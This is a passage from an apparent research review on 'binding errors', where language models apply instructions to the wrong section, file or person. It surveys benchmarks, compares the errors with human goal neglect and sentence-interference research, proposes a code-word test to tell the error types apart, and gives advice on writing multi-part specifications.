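LongGenBench, another benchmark in Kutomanov's review, does assign instructions to separate places. Models must write a long text with certain facts in certain parts, such as a diary that mentions a birthday in the entry for 29 June. In texts of 16,000 tokens, Qwen2-72B met only 24% of these requirements. The benchmark counts attaching the birthday to the wrong day, such as 28 June, and leaving it out entirely as the same failure.

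Classifications of errors often have the same gap. *ANCHOR* (2026) sorts 20,726 broken constraints from coding tasks into six patterns, including ones where the model apparently didn't notice the constraint, misunderstood it or gave it low priority. None covers constraints applied to the wrong file or function. *LongSearchEval* (2026), which classifies search agents' errors, comes closer. It has one category for choosing the wrong entity and another for attaching information to the wrong item, field or column, although the second also includes formatting errors.

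*HINTBench* (2026) defines an error in which an agent takes an authorised kind of action on an unauthorised target. In one example, the user asks an agent to delete draft_old.docx, and the agent also deletes final_proposal.docx. In all the benchmark's examples of this error, the agent carries out the request and then repeats the action on something else. The instruction spreads to a second entity instead of swapping with another instruction, so a test that looked only for swaps would miss the error.

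Requests from several people create further opportunities for binding errors. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) cites reports of shared assistants in homes, care settings and vehicles that associated one person's conversation history with another person. Some of these errors may start when the assistant misidentifies a voice. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling each person's written instructions with their name. It scores the response for each person separately, but a missing response scores zero, so the scores combine omissions with other failures.

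LIFT-Bench is the benchmark closest to a test of binding in written instructions. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had models write documents from outlines in which each section had its own instructions, which applied only to that section. In a document about ice hockey championships, for example, the history section had to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times.

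Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of instructions for a section fixed and added instructions to the rest of the document. The table shows how much the section's score changed with each increase.

| Model | Change in the section's score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.5% |

If models often applied one section's instructions to another, adding instructions elsewhere should have hurt the stronger models more than it did. GPT-5 nano's larger decline could come from these binding errors or from omissions. The language instructions could distinguish the two. If one section should be in German and the next in French, a second section in German shows that the wrong language came from the first section, while a second section in English suggests that the model ignored the instruction.

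Most of the strong models did worse on instructions for the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on documents with separate sections and 0.71 on documents without them. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order in two small Qwen models. They did best with constraints on the whole response, worse with constraints on particular positions, and worst with nested constraints, such as a rule about the last sentence of every paragraph.

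The two results are compatible because the requests identify their entities differently. A heading names a section, but a model has to work out which sentences come last. LIFT-Bench's whole-document tasks also apply every instruction to the same text, where the instructions can constrain one another. Whether an instruction names its entity may therefore matter more than how much of the response it covers.

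Kutomanov's own experiment comes closest to showing where each error came from. The model rewrites a text of random nouns using rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*". Each replacement word belongs to only one rule and doesn't appear in the original text, so if the model replaces "lake" with the wrong rule's word, we can tell which rule the word came from. Kutomanov scored each replacement only as right or wrong, but anyone can regenerate the tasks from the published settings and count these errors in a current model.

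Kutomanov tested only one model, GPT-4o mini from 2024. It could follow about 37 rules at 95% accuracy under the easiest conditions, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. With eight rules, it got about half the replacements right in a text with eight different words and nearly all of them right in a longer text with 64. The number of rules alone is therefore a poor measure of load. Perhaps the rules interfere more when the model has to switch between them at every word, or perhaps the model loses its place in a repetitive text.

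### Independent errors and swapped pairs

Two illustrative models, with invented error rates, show how binding errors could affect a list differently from omissions. In the first, the system follows each of *n* instructions independently with probability 0.98, so it completes the list with probability

0.98ⁿ

In the second, the only errors are swaps. A list of *n* instructions contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the system swaps each pair with probability 0.005. It completes the list with probability

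0.995^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

| Instructions | Pairs | List correct, independent errors | List correct, swaps | Each instruction wrong, independent errors | Each instruction wrong, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 190 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 2.0% | 9.1% |

With five instructions, each one fails equally often in the two models. Swaps still leave more lists intact, because each swap puts two errors in the same list. As the list grows, every instruction gains more partners to swap with, and the second model falls behind at ten instructions. (The calculation ignores the possibility that a second swap undoes the first.)

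We can't identify swaps from a curve of whole-list success alone. Suppose errors are independent, but each instruction becomes less reliable as the list grows and succeeds with probability 0.9975^(*n* − 1). The system then completes the list with probability 0.9975^(*n*(*n* − 1)), which is almost exactly the swap curve. Vasileva's test had no entities to swap, yet its pass rates followed a formula of this form, with a lower starting point and a steeper decline.

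Failure rates for individual instructions would help distinguish the two explanations. With 20 instructions per list, both predict that the system completes 39% of its lists, but each instruction fails 9.1% of the time if the cause is swaps and 4.6% of the time if it is a general loss of reliability.

Swaps should also make failures occur together. In the swap model, the correlation between two instructions' failures is about 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.25 for a list of five and 0.05 for a list of 20. A low correlation in a long list is therefore weak evidence against swaps, and short lists provide a better test. The content of the errors is more informative than either measure. If the model applies paragraph 7's instruction to paragraph 3 and paragraph 3's to paragraph 7, a general loss of reliability is an unlikely explanation.

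### Human errors with instructions and sentences

Research on goal neglect in people is closer to this task than the experiments with coloured letters. In goal neglect, a person ignores part of a task despite being able to describe what it requires. Duncan and colleagues (2008), in *Goal Neglect and Spearman's g*, found that neglect depended on the complexity of the whole set of instructions. Making one part of the task more demanding while people performed it did not make them neglect another part.

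Goal neglect predicts omissions, which were the main error on IFScale's longest lists. It also predicts that instructions for other parts of a task will hurt performance even when they are irrelevant to the current part. GPT-5 nano's results on LIFT-Bench fit this prediction, but the stronger models' results fit it only weakly. Competing work reduced compliance in Mittal's experiments, which differs from what Duncan and colleagues found in people.

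The comparison is also limited because a model can read the rule from its prompt, whereas a person who states a rule after ignoring it must have remembered it. A model's correct restatement is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule was influencing its behaviour when it ignored the rule.

Following spoken instructions depends on working memory. Gathercole and colleagues (2008) had young children carry out sequences such as touching one coloured object and then putting another in a container, and children with better working memory did better. Memory should limit models less, since their instructions usually stay in the input. But repeating instructions still helps models, which shows that they don't always use an instruction just because it is in the input.

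People and models may handle changing instructions differently. In Fallon and colleagues' experiment, people made more swap errors when they had to ignore new arrows, but not when new arrows replaced the old ones. The colours and locations of the irrelevant arrows also affected swap errors more when people were ignoring than when they were updating. Models, however, can have serious trouble when new values replace old ones. In a study by Wang and Sun that Kutomanov reviews, models read a stream of updates and then gave the latest value for each key. Accuracy fell as the number of outdated values grew. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two keys to below 5% with 46, even though the inputs were the same length.

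This comparison is uneven because people replaced one pair of arrows while models processed up to 400 updates per key. People also confuse old and new information when they learn many similar lists in succession, which psychologists call proactive interference. Still, we shouldn't expect a model to handle a long series of revised instructions just because people handle a single correction easily.

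Sentence comprehension offers a closer parallel to applying an instruction to the wrong entity. Gordon, Hendrick and Johnson (2001), in *Memory Interference During Language Processing*, found that people have more difficulty with a phrase like "the banker that the barber praised" than with "the banker that Joe praised". One explanation is that the reader has to retrieve the right noun on reaching the verb, and two descriptions are harder to tell apart than a description and a name. Van Dyke and McElree (2006), in *Retrieval Interference in Sentence Comprehension*, had people memorise a few nouns before reading a sentence. The nouns interfered more when they could also have been the object of the sentence's verb.

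These experiments mostly measure reading difficulty, not swapped instructions. But they vary how well several entities match the description a reader uses to find one of them, and written requests vary in this way too. The look-up view predicts that models will make the same kind of confusion, and the agents that acted on the wrong person called Alex may be an example.

Goal neglect is therefore a better guide to omitted instructions than illusory conjunctions are, and sentence interference is a better guide to misdirected ones. Illusory conjunctions predict that a wrong value will come from another entity in the request, but any theory in which entities compete predicts the same. The conditions that distinguish illusory conjunctions from other errors, such as brief displays and crowding in peripheral vision, have no clear counterpart in a written list.

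### A decisive test

A test could distinguish binding errors from other errors by giving every entity a unique value, so that a wrong value can be traced to its source. For example, a prompt could name 16 paragraphs in a document and assign each a different code word for the model to add at its end. The prompt would also list 64 permitted codes, leaving 48 unassigned. If a paragraph ends with another paragraph's code, the model has made a binding error. An unassigned code is a feature error, and a missing code is an omission.

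The unassigned codes allow the same correction for guessing as in the human experiments. If 20 paragraphs end with another paragraph's code and six end with an unassigned one, guessing would account for about two of the 20.

Researchers would then vary one source of difficulty at a time.

| What varies | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entities | 4, 8, 16 or 32 paragraphs | Total length, using filler |
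| Similarity of entities | Marlow and Marley, or Marlow and Quint | Codes and positions |
| Similarity of values | Codes that share most of their letters, or none | Names and positions |
| Distance | The instructions for Marlow and Marley are next to each other or far apart | Names, codes and length |
| Competing work | The model also translates each paragraph, or doesn't | Number of assignments |

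If models rely on position to find an instruction, most wrong codes should come from neighbouring entries in the list, even when the names are dissimilar. In a list of 16, 12.5% of wrong codes would come from a neighbour if they were chosen at random. If similar names cause the errors, a model should give Marlow the code for Marley even when their instructions are far apart in the list. Goal neglect predicts that the model will omit codes rather than give wrong ones.

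The results should also show whether errors are reciprocal. If Marlow receives Marley's code and Marley receives Marlow's, the model has swapped two instructions. If both receive Marley's code, it has copied one and lost the other. The pairwise calculation above covers only swaps.

Two further conditions would help explain the errors. Researchers could give the model the same paragraphs one at a time, each with only the relevant instruction, to measure how often it fails without competition from the others. They could also ask which code belongs to Marlow without requesting any edits. If the model answers correctly but still adds the wrong code when editing, it can find the assignment but doesn't reliably apply it. A multimodal version could use numbered badges for people in a photograph, with similar clothes replacing similar names.

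### Writing a multi-part specification

Most of the evidence for practical advice concerns compliance in general, not binding errors. The best-supported step is to repeat instructions near the point where the model will use them, which helped in both MMMT-IF and Mittal's experiments. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested repetition on pairs of nouns and actions. They used a probe to read a pair from the model's internal state, then repeated that pair just before the question. This raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average across six models. Inserting a wrong pair lowered accuracy by about 10 points, so an outdated or mistaken reminder can do harm.

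For a document with several sections, this advice suggests placing each instruction beside the section it concerns. Strong models do well when instructions are grouped under section names, as in LIFT-Bench, but Goldstein and colleagues did not compare this arrangement with a single list at the top.

Distinct names take little effort and remove one source of ambiguity. "Alex Chen in accounts" is safer than "Alex", and a full file name is safer than "the old draft". This advice is based on research on human sentence comprehension and on agents' mistakes with ambiguous targets, not on an experiment that varied the names in a list of instructions.

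Handling one entity per step is most worthwhile with small models, or when acting on the wrong entity would have serious consequences. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting long requests into smaller tasks. *Judged in Company* (2026) cites a study in which 1% to 27% of screening decisions changed when a model judged items in batches of 20 instead of one at a time. The changed decisions weren't necessarily worse, but they show that the other items in a batch can influence the result. The strongest models lost little on LIFT-Bench, which suggests that they often don't need such separation when every section has a clear name.

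A final check should name both the entity and its instruction, as in "Is section 2 in French?", because checking only that one of the sections is in French would miss a swap. When Vasileva had models check and revise their own answers, the share of lists they fully satisfied rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not change for Claude Opus 4.7. Elder and colleagues' method of correcting answers raised compliance by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 points with ten.

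In Vasileva's tests, letting models try five times produced only about two fifths of the improvement that five independent attempts would have, because models tended to repeat the same failures. Asking models to plan before answering gave no consistent benefit. When an instruction has a definite result, such as a file name or a code word, a program can check each assignment without relying on the model that made the mistake.
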